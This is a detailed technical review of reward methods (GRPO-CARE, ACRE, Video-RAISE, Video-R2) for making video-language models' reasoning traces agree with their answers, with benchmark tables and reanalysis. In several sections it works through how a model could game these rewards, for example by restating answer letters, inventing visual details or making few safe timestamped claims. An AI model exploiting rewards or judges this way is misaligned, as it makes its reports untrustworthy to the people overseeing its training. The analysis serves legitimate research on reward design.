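*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the version published in the Findings of the computational linguistics conference ACL, reports the same results. It adds a human check of the consistency scores, tests of the reference model and other settings, more base models, text-only benchmarks and a statement of limitations.

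To check GPT-4.1's scores, human annotators labelled 50 responses it had scored as consistent and 50 it had scored as inconsistent. Their labels correlated with its scores at 0.82, which means the two agreed on about 91 of the 100 responses if the human labels were also split evenly. If the disagreements are GPT-4.1's errors, and it makes them equally often for both models, correcting for them would shrink the consistency gain from 24.5 points to about 20.

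The accuracy gain from the bonus looks fragile in the new tests. GRPO-CARE scored 51.6%, 50.4% and 51.1% on the three levels with a fixed reference model, and 52.7%, 53.5% and 51.2% with the model in training as its own reference. Both versions did worse than training without the bonus. Six of twelve alternative settings for the cap, the margin and the updates to the copy also scored below the no-bonus model on Level 1.

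Some of this may be noise between runs. Moving the copy 0.5% of the way every 50 steps is almost the same schedule as moving it 0.1% of the way every 10 steps, but the Level 1 scores were 56.8% and 52.5%. If scores from near-identical settings can differ by 4.3 points, the 1.6 to 2.6 points that the bonus adds could be chance. The larger improvement over ordinary GRPO is less likely to be chance, since it appears on all three levels and with other base models. On Level 3, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 35.4% after GRPO and 43.5% after GRPO-CARE.

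Qwen2-VL-7B scored 44.9% on Level 3 with GRPO and 53.8% with GRPO-CARE, but the comparison may not be fair. The GRPO score matches the one in the March 2025 study, which used frames of about 64,000 pixels, compared with about 100,000 in the GRPO-CARE setup. If the GRPO-CARE run used the larger frames, its input had more visual detail.

### Transfer to other benchmarks

Chen and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter model on six general video benchmarks, with 32 frames. They trained one version on SEED-Bench-R1 and another on Video-R1's data for 1,000 steps, and took Video-R1's scores from its own paper. The last column, from *FrameGRPO* (2026), gives two runs of ordinary GRPO on the same base model under a different setup. All figures are percentages:

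| Benchmark | Base | GRPO-CARE, SEED-Bench-R1 | GRPO-CARE, Video-R1 data | Video-R1 | Ordinary GRPO, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 30.1 | 34.3 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 34.1, 34.0 |
| VideoMMMU | 48.1 | 51.6 | 50.4 | 52.3 | 52.0, 50.2 |
| MMVU | 60.0 | 66.2 | 65.8 | 63.8 | 65.6, 66.4 |
| MVBench | 59.0 | 63.2 | 65.1 | 63.9 | – |
| TempCompass | 72.6 | 74.3 | 73.5 | 73.2 | 74.4, 73.8 |
| VideoMME | 56.6 | 58.1 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 60.0, 59.8 |

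Both versions beat the base model on every benchmark, so what the model learned from the kitchen videos carries over to other material. The second version also matched or beat Video-R1 on five of the six without supervised fine-tuning. But these results are weak evidence that the bonus helps, because Chen and colleagues didn't test their own ordinary GRPO model on these benchmarks, and the scores in the last column are about as high as GRPO-CARE's.

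The text-only tests did include ordinary GRPO. After training on SEED-Bench-R1, GRPO-CARE scored 81.6% on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.1% for GRPO and 72.1% for the base model. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, GRPO-CARE scored 30.8%, GRPO 24.2% and the base model 28.8%. Those percentages fit a set of 198 questions, which would put GRPO-CARE only four questions ahead of the base model. The tests didn't include a model trained with neither the bonus nor the KL penalty, so the gains could also come from dropping the KL penalty.

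### Does a high likelihood come from the trace?

The reference model receives the video as well as the trace, so it may give the right answer a high probability even if the trace doesn't help. Time-R1 and VideoChat-R1, which Liu and colleagues tested alongside Video-R1, both scored about two points lower on VideoMME with a trace than without one.

Comparing rollouts within a group removes part of this problem. The right rollouts share a question, a video and a correct option, so differences in likelihood should come from their traces, unless the answers differ in form. Chen and colleagues' examples include both single letters and whole options. If the copy gives the letter C a probability of 0.70, a bare "C" has a likelihood of 0.70. Writing "C. hit ball with club" adds about five tokens that are nearly certain once the letter is there, which raises the average token probability to 0.95.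 If the grading program accepts both forms, a model could earn the bonus by writing longer answers.

The comparison also fails when the video alone makes the answer almost certain. In the golf example, the model wrote a trace for A and then answered C, so C was probably quite likely even after that trace. A copy with similar weights may also give C a high probability. Suppose it gives C a probability of 0.96 after the trace for A and 0.99 after a trace for C. The cap makes the two equal, and both rollouts earn the bonus. Chen and colleagues let the copy lag behind the model during training partly to avoid this self-confirmation, but about half of the copy's weights still come from the model by the end.

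A trace can make the right answer more likely without being true. Suppose the frames from the missile clip miss the pop-up. One rollout describes a Russian subscription notice that isn't in the frames and answers A. Another states that no text is visible and guesses A. The made-up notice makes A more likely, so the first trace gets the bonus, while the accurate trace may not. A trace that reaches A by eliminating implausible options can also get the bonus.

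GPT-4.1 judged the traces without the video, so the consistency gain isn't an artefact of what the copy sees. It is less clear whether the reasoning also becomes sounder. Son and colleagues reimplemented GRPO-CARE for their mathematics problems, which have no answer options, and it averaged 50.1%, against 49.5% for GRPO. Annotators then checked the traces for 100 problems that all the compared models had answered correctly, without knowing which model wrote each trace. They found unresolved errors or insufficient support in 27% of GRPO-CARE's traces and 32% of GRPO's, a difference that could easily be chance.

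Hiding the visual input from the copy is one way to make the likelihood depend on the trace. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) does something similar for still images. The model first describes the image, then tries to answer the question from its description alone, and the description is rewarded if that answer is right. The GRPO trace in the golf example would probably fail this test, because it never mentions the ball on the tee. An invented pop-up would still pass, because the second step doesn't compare the description with the image. ACRE keeps the visual input and asks the question again with the options shuffled.

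## ACRE: asking again with the options shuffled

GRPO-CARE scores a trace by how probable it makes the right answer. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed a more direct check in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*. Their method, ACRE, gives the model its own trace back with the options in a new order and asks for the answer again.

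### Sound traces with wrong answers

Huang and colleagues found that 18.4% of Video-R1-7B's outputs on MMVU had a sound reasoning trace followed by a wrong answer, while 2.5% had a flawed trace followed by a right one. Criticism of the correctness reward is mostly about the second case, which was about one-seventh as common here as the first.

Good reasoning that ends in a wrong answer also distorts training, because the answer's negative advantage applies to the whole trace. Huang and colleagues expect this to push models towards shorter, vaguer traces.

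The lucky case would be rare even if the model slipped at random when writing its answer. Video-R1 scored 62.9% on MMVU in these tests, so about 79% of its traces must have been sound (62.9 − 2.5 + 18.4). A slip after a sound trace always produces a wrong answer, while a slip after a flawed trace lands on the right option only about one time in four, because MMVU has about five options per question. If slips were equally likely after sound and flawed traces, the lucky case would make up about 1.2% of outputs. The observed rate of 2.5% is about twice that, so something other than random slips may be producing some of the correct answers that follow flawed traces.

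The 2.5% is also a poor measure of how often the model guesses, because a trace counts as sound even if the model eliminates the implausible options and then writes a convincing description of the clip.

The 18.4% may be too high. It implies that Video-R1 would have scored about 79% on MMVU if its answers had always matched its reasoning, well above the 73.3% that the newer Qwen3-VL-8B reached with BSPO. Some of the traces may have looked sound without leading to the right option.

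Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, found the opposite pattern on questions about still images. They trained four Qwen models of 2 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO and had GPT-5 compare each trace's conclusion with the final answer. When the two differed, the answer was right more often than the trace. On PuzzleVQA, a set of visual puzzles, 12.9% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's responses gave a right answer that didn't match the trace, and 3.6% gave a wrong answer that didn't match. Even if the trace was sound in all of the wrong, mismatched responses, right answers after faulty traces would still be more than three times as common as wrong answers after sound ones. The two studies used different tasks and judges, so neither ratio is necessarily typical of models trained this way.

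### The second answer and what it earns

For a video $x$ and a question $q$, the model writes a trace $t$ and an answer $a$ as usual. ACRE then shuffles the options, which turns the question into $S(q)$, and has the model answer again with the same video and trace:

$$\tilde a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, S(q), t)$$

The extra step takes little compute because the model doesn't write a new trace. On 4,600 video questions, training with ACRE took 5.6 GPU hours, compared with 4.5 for GRPO.

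ACRE adds a consistency reward to the usual reward for the first answer. The table gives the values Huang and colleagues chose and the total with a correctness reward of 1. The total excludes format and length. The last two columns show the advantages in a group of eight rollouts, with four in the top row and one in each of the others.

| First answer | Second answer | Consistency reward | Total | Advantage, ACRE | Advantage, ordinary GRPO |
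|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 | +0.64 | +0.77 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.61 | −1.29 |
| Wrong | Same wrong option | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.36 | −1.29 |
| Wrong | Different wrong option | 0 | 0 | −1.74 | −1.29 |

A right answer that fails the second time loses only 0.1, so ACRE does little to discourage lucky answers in a mixed group like this one. It has a much larger effect when the first answer is wrong and the second is right, because it halves the penalty. That suits the kind of mismatch Huang and colleagues found to be common.

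The 0.1 difference matters more when all eight first answers are right, because GRPO then enlarges small differences in reward. But ACRE also uses Video-R1's length bonus of 0.2, which can outweigh consistency. A right first answer in a 400-token response earns 2.1 even if it fails the second time, while one in a 300-token response that passes the second time earns 2.0.

Asking twice ought to make guessing less profitable. Two independent guesses among four options are both right once in sixteen times:

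$$\tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{16}$$

A reward given only for two right answers would therefore give a pure guesser very little. But ACRE also gives 0.9 when exactly one answer is right, which happens six times in sixteen, and 0.3 when both answers are the same wrong option, which happens three times in sixteen. The guesser's consistency reward averages about 0.46, and adding the correctness reward brings the average total to 0.71. That is 35% of the maximum of 2, compared with 25% of the maximum under the correctness reward alone.

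The two guesses are independent only if the model guesses after writing the trace. Suppose it doesn't detect the pop-up in the missile clip, guesses that the text is a subscription notification, and writes that in the trace. The second answer will probably repeat the guess, and both answers will be right one time in four. If the model first eliminates two options, both will be right half the time. Shuffling doesn't reveal that it eliminated options, because a weather update is just as implausible in position A as in position D.

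### Letters or option texts

In the original question, the subscription notification is option A. Suppose the trace describes the notification and ends with "the answer is A", and the shuffle then moves the notification to C and puts the weather update at A. Whether the two answers agree depends on what the program compares:

| Second answer | Comparing letters | Comparing option texts |
|---|---|---|
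| A, copied from the end of the trace | Agree | Disagree |
| C, chosen from the description | Disagree | Agree |

Comparing letters would reward the model for copying. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts each letter back to its option before checking agreement. ACRE's formulas define answers as members of the option set, which implies that ACRE compares the options' text. Huang and colleagues attribute their low scores to traces that end with a letter, which becomes misleading once the options move. That explanation also makes sense only if ACRE compares text.

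A trace can therefore fail the test even if only its last sentence is wrong. Conversely, if a trace wrongly ends in "the answer is C" and the shuffle puts the right option at C, copying the letter gives a right second answer and earns 0.9. The easiest way for a model to do better is to end its traces with the option's text or to ignore any letter there, and neither requires better reasoning about the video.

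Copying a letter from a trace is a different problem from generally preferring one letter. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) measures that preference by calculating accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is A, B, C or D, then taking the standard deviation of the four accuracies. In one test of video models, *Addressing Blind Guessing* (2024) makes all the options identical, so any preference must come from position or label.

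Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a text model, to choose the same option in every order, then tested the effects of label and position separately. On TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, the model made its most common choice in 83.8% of the 24 possible arrangements when only the labels changed and in 80.5% when only the order changed, so it was still somewhat sensitive to both.

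### Two tests that moved in opposite directions

Huang and colleagues started from Video-R1's fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, the version before reinforcement learning, and trained it further with either GRPO or ACRE. They then measured trace-answer consistency by having GPT-4o-mini judge whether the answer fitted the trace. People also checked 50 items from each of two benchmarks. A separate test counted how often the model chose the same option after shuffling, again with the video and trace unchanged. All figures are percentages:

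| Test | Benchmark | Fine-tuned | GRPO | ACRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, GPT-4o-mini | MMVU | 82.3 | 79.7 | 82.8 |
| Consistency, GPT-4o-mini | MathVista (images) | 85.2 | 81.3 | 87.5 |
| Consistency, people | MMVU, 50 items | 86 | 82 | 86 |
| Consistency, people | MathVista, 50 items | 88 | 82 | 90 |
| Same option after shuffling | MMVU | 31.4 | 49.8 | 74.6 |
| Same option after shuffling | VideoMME | 12.5 | 25.6 | 29.6 |
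| Same option after shuffling | TempCompass | 5.9 | 10.4 | 17.3 |

GRPO lowered consistency on MMVU by 2.6 points, and ACRE restored it to about its earlier level. The human checks show a difference in the same direction, but the gap between 82% and 86% is only two of the 50 items. Cao and colleagues provide better evidence of the decline. They collected about 719,000 responses from early, middle and late in GRPO training on image tasks and found that mismatches persisted throughout and often became more common.

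The same GRPO training made answers more stable under shuffling. Both changes could occur because GRPO loosens the connection between trace and answer. The answer would then contradict the trace more often, and a misleading letter at the end of the trace would do less harm. The model still has the video when it answers the second time, so it can find the right option without using the trace. A model that ignored its trace completely could do very well on the shuffling test.

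Greater accuracy can also make answers more stable, because a model that can work out the correct answer will pick it whatever order the options are in. This may partly explain the results for Zheng and colleagues' Llama model, which wrote a new trace for each order. Ordinary GRPO raised its consistency across orders on TinyMMLU from 68.9% to 77.9% and its accuracy from 54.2% to 67.3%. Greater accuracy can't explain the MMVU result, because GRPO slightly lowered accuracy there.

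ACRE's best result, 74.6%, came from a test that closely resembles its training. On VideoMME it was only four points above GRPO, and the model still changed its choice on 70% of the questions after the options were shuffled. It had answered 54.5% of the VideoMME questions correctly in the original order, so it must have changed some correct answers.

### Accuracy

The main experiment used 9,200 questions, half about videos and half about images. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

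| Benchmark | Fine-tuned | GRPO | ACRE | Video-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 52.8 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 55.8 |
| MMVU | 61.3 | 60.8 | 65.6 | 62.9 |
| TempCompass | 69.2 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 71.3 |
| MathVerse (images) | 45.6 | 46.1 | 48.1 | 47.7 |
| MathVista (images) | 68.0 | 70.4 | 71.5 | 68.7 |

ACRE averaged 2.2 points more than GRPO on the video benchmarks and 1.5 points more on the math benchmarks. It roughly matched Video-R1, which used a dataset 28 times as large. When Huang and colleagues trained on the video questions alone, ACRE still beat GRPO by 1.5 points on MathVista and 1.2 on MathVerse.

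Nearly three quarters of the gain on video comes from MMVU, the benchmark on which Huang and colleagues report their comparison of reward values. The five other reward settings they tried scored between 62.9% and 64.5%, averaging 63.8%. Every setting beat GRPO's 60.8%, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing one particular setting, but a fairer estimate of it is about 3 points instead of 4.8.

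One of those settings gave a reward of 1.0 instead of 0.9 when exactly one answer was right, so a right first answer got the same reward whether or not the model gave it again after the shuffle. The model still scored 64.5%, 3.7 points above GRPO, so most of the gain seems to have little to do with favouring stable right answers. It could come from the milder treatment of traces that reach the right option on the second try. Some of it may be chance, since small changes in the reward values moved the score by up to 2.7 points.

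Cao and colleagues found that more consistency can come with less accuracy. They trained a small classifier to judge whether a trace supports its answer, a check that also works on questions without options. When they added the classifier's score directly to the correctness reward, as ACRE does with its own consistency reward, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL was inconsistent on only 1.2% of CVBench, a test of visual perception. But its accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 77.8% under ordinary GRPO. Late in training, most rollouts in a group received the same correctness reward, so differences in consistency largely determined the advantage. Calculating a separate advantage for each reward before combining them raised accuracy to 78.2%, but 7.4% of responses were inconsistent, not much better than the 8.1% under GRPO.

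### Reading the trace without the video

To find out whether a trace contains enough to support its answer, a test has to take the video away. *Let VLMs Grade Their Own Thoughts*, which Xi and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, does this with a separate model. DeepSeek V3, which reads only text, receives the question, the options in their original order and the trace, and picks the option that the trace supports. The "match" columns give the share of questions on which it picked the same answer as the video model, and the last column gives its own accuracy. All figures are percentages:

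| Source of the trace | Match, MMVU | Match, VideoMME | Match, TempCompass | DeepSeek V3's accuracy, MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.5 | 25.0 | 87.8 | 54.2 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 52.3 | 90.5 | 93.5 | 61.9 |
| After GRPO, without fine-tuning | 47.2 | 37.3 | 43.7 | 45.7 |
| Video-RAISE | 94.9 | 93.4 | 95.9 | 66.7 |

Video-RAISE is Xi and colleagues' own method. The base model's figures are low partly because it often wrote its reasoning outside the tags the program used to extract the trace.

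The GRPO model's low figures have another likely cause. In one example, its whole trace is "let me think", "hmm" and similar phrases, followed by a letter. Such a trace doesn't contradict the answer, but it contains no reasoning that DeepSeek V3 could use to choose an option. The 45.7% accuracy on MMVU is close to the 48.6% that Zhang and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the video, so DeepSeek V3 may have been answering mostly from the question and options. Running the same test with an empty trace would show how much the traces add.

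If the options stay in order, a model can recover the answer by copying the letter from the trace. In Xi and colleagues' worked example, the question is which object is closest to a telephone. The trace identifies the monitor and ends with "The answer is C", so DeepSeek V3 could reach C by copying the letter. On VideoMME, DeepSeek V3 recovered 90.5% of the fine-tuned model's answers from its traces with the options in place, while Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned model kept only 12.5% of its answers when the options moved. Copied letters would explain much of this gap, although different models read the traces and only one of them had the video.

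Video-RAISE's reward may even encourage such endings. Like GRPO-CARE's likelihood bonus, it depends on how probable the answer is after the trace. With $p_j$ as the probability of the answer's $j$th token and $\sigma^2$ as the variance of those probabilities, the reward for multiple-choice questions is

$$r = e^{-2\sigma^2}\prod_j p_j^{\,w_j}, \qquad w_j = e^{-0.5j}$$

For a one-letter answer, the variance is zero, and the reward rises from 0.66 to 0.99 as the letter's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99. Writing "the answer is B" at the end of the trace makes the letter B almost certain, whether or not the preceding sentences support it. Both Video-RAISE traces in the paper's case studies end by stating the answer. With 16 frames, the version of the method that scored highest on MMVU was still more accurate than GRPO on all six benchmarks, by 0.6 to 4.7 points.

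ACRE's shuffle detects when an answer letter was merely copied, but it leaves the video available. Xi and colleagues' text-only reader has no access to the video, though it can still copy a letter from the trace. A stricter test would hide the video, delete any option letters from the trace and shuffle the options. If a reader could then recover the answer more often than with an empty trace, the trace must contain information that supports the answer, though that information could be invented.

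Even that test wouldn't show that the model used the trace. Researchers would have to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) do something close to this during training in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*. They cut a trace short, have the model complete it several times with small changes to the image, and give less weight to traces whose completions reach different answers. Accuracy rose by up to 7.7 points on six benchmarks. Cutting the trace short can also remove an answer letter at the end. But Wang and colleagues assume that sound reasoning always reaches the right option, and Huang and colleagues found that it didn't in 18.4% of Video-R1's outputs.

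In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave questions about images to Video-R1 and four other models tuned from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. They intervened more forcefully, beginning each trace with a false statement in favour of a wrong option and letting the model continue. Accuracy fell substantially, so the text of a trace affects the answer. But many of the answers that were still right contradicted the trace, so the models must have reached them some other way.

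Zhao and colleagues also replaced the trace with a sentence containing no reasoning. On CVBench, Video-R1's accuracy was 72.7% with its own trace and 73.0% with the replacement, but the entropy of its answer rose from 0.15 to 4.13. The trace had made the model much more certain of its answers but no more accurate.

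## Video-R2: measuring agreement and rewarding timestamps

In *Video-R2*, Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues (2025) gave three models a clip about Visa and asked how many transactions the company handles a day. Video-R1 and VideoChat-R1, another model trained with GRPO, both concluded in their traces that the answer was option A, then answered E. Video-R2, the paper's own 7-billion-parameter model, found an on-screen figure of 23,666 transactions per second at 1:45 and converted it to a daily total of about 2.04 billion.

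Maaz and colleagues attribute the mismatch to models that rely on the text and general knowledge and make little use of the video. They propose a measure of agreement between trace and answer, a measure of how visual a trace sounds, and a reward for describing events with the correct timestamps.

### Two measures

Think-Answer Consistency (TAC) is the share of right answers that match the conclusion of the trace:

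$$\text{TAC} = \frac{\text{right answers that match the trace's conclusion}}{\text{all right answers}}$$

A text-only language model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, reads the trace and extracts the last option explicitly chosen there. It extracts the final answer separately, and a program compares the two. Maaz and colleagues leave out wrong answers because a model that is consistently wrong could otherwise score well. They don't give the correct answer to the Visa question, so the mismatch lowers both earlier models' scores only if E is right.

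TAC therefore misses some clear contradictions. For a football clip, Video-R1 correctly concludes in its trace that a player got a yellow card for knocking over an opponent, but then picks another option. TAC doesn't count this contradiction because the final answer is wrong. Video-R2's response to the same question counts as consistent, although its trace places the foul at 1:12 and later at 0:12.

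The Video Attention Score (VAS) is the same judge's rating, from 0 to 10, of how much a trace appears to rely on the video. It doesn't use the model's attention weights. The judge never sees the video and is told to score the trace's statements whether or not they are true, so invented details would score as well as real ones. In one example, the question is about the hair colour of a boy playing the guitar. Video-R1 reasoned that golden hair would suit a carefree child and scored 1. Video-R2 described a blond boy in a black T-shirt on a bench at 0:50 and scored 9.

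Measuring whether a model actually relies on the video requires changing the video. *Accuracy Is Not Evidence* (2026) describes such a test for models that locate events in time. Hiding the frames that showed the event cut one Qwen model's success rate from 52.3% to 8.7%, while hiding the same number of other frames did not lower it.

VAS also depends on the judge. When Maaz and colleagues repeated the scoring with Qwen3-32B, the new scores had an average correlation of 0.71 with the original ones, so one judge's scores explain about half of the variation in the other's. The correlation was lowest, at 0.65, for Video-R2's traces.

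### How the timestamp reward works

Each training question comes with a reference trace that describes events in the video and when they happen. For each rollout, the reward works like this:

1. The judge model extracts every timestamp in the rollout's trace, with a short statement of what happens then. It does the same for the reference trace.
2. A program looks for pairs of statements no more than 2 seconds apart.
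3. A small model turns both statements into vectors. The pair matches in meaning if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, is at least 0.75.
4. The program uses each reference statement only once, so repeating a statement earns nothing extra.
5. The reward is the fraction of the rollout's statements that have a match. The program pays it only if the judge finds that the trace and answer agree.

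With $n$ statements in the rollout and $m$ matches, the total is

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{format}} + g\,\frac{m}{n}$$

where $g$ is 1 if the trace and answer agree and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the reference trace for the missile clip has two statements, "The missile lifts off" at 0:05 and "A Russian subscription notice appears" at 0:12. A rollout makes three, with these invented similarities:

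| Rollout's statement | Closest reference in time | Gap | Similarity | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:04, the missile leaves the launcher | 0:05, lift-off | 1 s | 0.81 | Yes |
| 0:13, a notice in Russian pops up | 0:12, subscription notice | 1 s | 0.78 | Yes |
| 0:30, smoke covers the launch site | 0:12, subscription notice | 18 s | – | No |

Two of the three statements match, so the timestamp reward is 0.67 if the trace concludes A and the model answers A. If the trace concludes that the notice is a warning message, option C, and the model still answers A, the timestamp reward is 0. The next table puts this rollout in a group of eight, leaving out the format reward:

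| Rollouts | Answer | Trace agrees | Statements matched | Total | Advantage | Advantage, ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Right | Yes | 2 of 3 | 1.67 | +0.74 | +0.58 |
| 1 | Right | Yes | 1 of 1 | 2 | +1.27 | +0.58 |
| 1 | Right | Yes | None made | 1 | −0.33 | +0.58 |
| 1 | Right | No | 2 of 3 | 1 | −0.33 | +0.58 |
| 1 | Wrong | Yes | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | −0.87 | −1.73 |
| 1 | Wrong | No | 2 of 3 | 0 | −1.94 | −1.73 |

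Ordinary GRPO would reinforce a right answer whose reasoning trace contradicts it, but training now discourages such an answer. It discourages a right answer with a sound trace just as strongly if the trace has no timestamps, because agreement affects the reward only when at least one timestamp matches. Maaz and colleagues print two examples of rollouts that fail the agreement check. Neither had a matching timestamp, so the check did not change their rewards.

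The matching also sometimes rejects correct statements and rewards traces that contain errors. In a clip of someone skipping rope, a rollout correctly reported a second cartwheel one second after the reference time, but the similarity was only 0.67, so the statement didn't count. In a cooking clip, a rollout earned the full timestamp reward for reading the word "ELITE" on a spatula, although its trace described the red lettering as probably black or dark brown.

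### Training data and results

Maaz and colleagues started with about 200,000 questions from five public datasets, four of which also supplied data for Video-R1. A language model rated the questions' difficulty, and the researchers kept about 15,000 of the hardest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial Google model, wrote the reference traces from the video, the question and the correct answer. The final set has 15,271 questions about 11,816 videos. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 10,467 of the traces with supervised fine-tuning and on the other 4,804 questions, which were the hardest in the set, with GRPO.

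The researchers printed the time on each frame so the model could read timestamps instead of estimating them. GRPO used at most 32 frames per video, which puts frames about 1.8 seconds apart in a clip of average length (58 seconds). The 2-second tolerance is therefore roughly one frame. Gemini's timestamps could also be off by up to about 2 seconds, so a statement can earn the reward even if it is about 4 seconds from the real event.

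Maaz and colleagues tested all the models on 11 benchmarks with up to 128 frames. VideoRFT, one of the models they compared, was trained with a reward for descriptions that resemble the frames. The averages, with VAS as a percentage of its maximum, were:

| Model | Accuracy | TAC | VAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answering directly | 51.9 | – | – |
| Video-R1 | 51.0 | 73.6 | 45.9 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 50.3 | 76.8 | 48.9 |
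| VideoRFT | 51.3 | 79.5 | 60.8 |
| Video-R2 | 53.0 | 81.6 | 69.4 |

Video-R2 had the highest VAS on every benchmark and the highest TAC on eight. It was also the only one of these reasoning models to beat the base model's direct answers, by 1.1 points on average. But nearly all of that gain comes from SciVideoBench, a benchmark of scientific videos, where accuracy rose from 16.4% to 28.4%. On the other ten benchmarks, the gains and losses almost cancel out. Video-R1, VideoChat-R1 and VideoRFT also scored about 26% on SciVideoBench, so that improvement probably doesn't depend on the timestamp reward.

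### What each part adds

The next table shows results as the parts of the method are added one at a time, followed by results for two variants. The last column is average accuracy times average TAC, which estimates the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with a matching trace. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Accuracy | TAC | VAS | Right, with matching trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
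| None, prompted to reason | 47.3 | 55.5 | 44.3 | 26 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.9 | 96.8 | 69.7 | 47 |
| Then ordinary GRPO | 52.3 | 76.8 | 68.0 | 40 |
| With the timestamp reward | 52.7 | 77.5 | 69.9 | 41 |
| With the agreement gate as well (Video-R2) | 53.0 | 81.6 | 69.4 | 43 |
| Variant: separate agreement reward, no gate | 49.3 | 98.4 | 74.5 | 49 |
| Variant: reward also covers missed events | 51.8 | 85.8 | 70.8 | 44 |

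Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy by 3.4 points but lowered TAC by 20, a much larger loss of consistency than the 2.6 points Huang and colleagues found on MMVU. Even if all the new right answers had contradicted their traces, TAC would have fallen only to about 90%, so GRPO must also have made answers contradict their traces on the kind of questions the fine-tuned model could already answer consistently.

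The published table gives ordinary GRPO an overall VAS of 61.5, but that repeats its average for the six reasoning benchmarks. The average over all 11 benchmarks is 68.0, the figure used above. The timestamp reward therefore raised VAS by about 2 points, not the 8.4 that Maaz and colleagues report. Video-R2's final VAS is slightly lower than it was after fine-tuning, so its lead over other models comes from the fine-tuning, where it learned to imitate Gemini's traces.

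Adding the agreement gate to the timestamp reward raised TAC by 4.1 points and accuracy by 0.3 points, though the accuracy gain is small enough to be chance. The gate works by withholding the timestamp reward, so it can't be used alone. The closest test of its effect alone is the variant that rewards agreement separately, whether or not the answer is right. This variant brought TAC close to 100% but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. It gives the same reward to a wrong answer that follows the trace as to a right answer that contradicts it, if their timestamps score equally. Making a model's answers agree with its traces can lower accuracy when the answers are better than the traces.

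Maaz and colleagues prefer Video-R2 to this variant because Video-R2 is more accurate. The variant may be better for someone who needs to check the reasoning, since it gives more right answers with a matching trace.

### Three consistency measures

After training with their respective methods, the models in the three agreement studies have almost the same consistency rate:

| | GRPO-CARE | ACRE | Video-R2 |
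|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B |
| What counts as consistent | The trace sufficiently supports the answer | The judge finds that answer and trace fit | The last stated conclusion is the same as the answer |
| Answers counted | Right and wrong | Right and wrong | Right only |
| Benchmark | SEED-Bench-R1 | MMVU | Average of 11 |
| After ordinary GRPO | 57.9% | 79.7% | 76.8% |
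| After the proposed method | 82.4% | 82.8% | 81.6% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the methods. Suppose a trace gives good reasons for C but ends with "so the answer is A", and the model answers A. Video-R2's measure counts this as consistent, while Chen and colleagues, who ask whether the reasoning supports the answer, would probably not. The 57.9% for ordinary GRPO may be due to this stricter standard, the harder planning questions or a real difference in the models.

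Counting only right answers can also change the result substantially. Video-R1's consistency on VSI-Bench is 51.7% for right answers but 79.4% for all answers. On SciVideoBench, the figures are 62.7% and 81.9%. Video-R1's accuracy there is 26.8%, so about 10% of all its responses were right answers that contradicted the trace, and about 8% were wrong answers that contradicted it. If these mismatches were random slips to one of at least three other options, no more than a third of them would be right. About 55% were right, so the final answer must sometimes have depended on information that the trace's conclusion did not.

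Estimates can differ even for the same model on the same benchmark. Maaz and colleagues' figures imply that 9.6% of Video-R1's responses on MMVU were right answers with a mismatched reasoning trace. Huang and colleagues put right answers after flawed reasoning at 2.5%. The total share of mismatches was similar, at about 18% and 21%, but the studies used different judges, frame settings and definitions.

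Mismatch rates also depend on the benchmark. Using the same judge, Cao and colleagues found mismatches in 9.6% of Qwen2-VL-7B's responses on CVBench and 30.2% on PuzzleVQA after GRPO training for each type of task. A fair comparison of GRPO-CARE, ACRE and Video-R2 would test all three models on the same questions and use the same judge for every response.

### Earning the reward without better viewing

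A model can satisfy the agreement gate by choosing an option first and restating its text at the end of the trace, a strategy that would also pass ACRE's shuffling test. The judge is instructed to check whether the trace supports the answer when it applies the gate, but only to find the last explicit conclusion when it measures TAC. The same Qwen model judges both training and evaluation, so a model that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would also score better in evaluation.

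The timestamp reward also favours traces with few, safe statements. Suppose a model can make one statement with a 90% chance of matching and two more with a 60% chance each. Making only the first earns 0.9 on average, while making all three earns 0.7. The model can take the content of a safe statement from the question itself. For one riding clip, the question was why a rider passed a jump without taking it, and the matching statement was that the rider rode straight past the jump.

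The time is harder to guess, because a 2-second tolerance on either side covers about 5 seconds of a 58-second clip. A random guess at one event would have about a 9% chance of matching. This is the strongest feature of the reward, because a model usually has to find the event to earn it. Events in the opening seconds are an exception, since a model could learn to describe the start of every clip.

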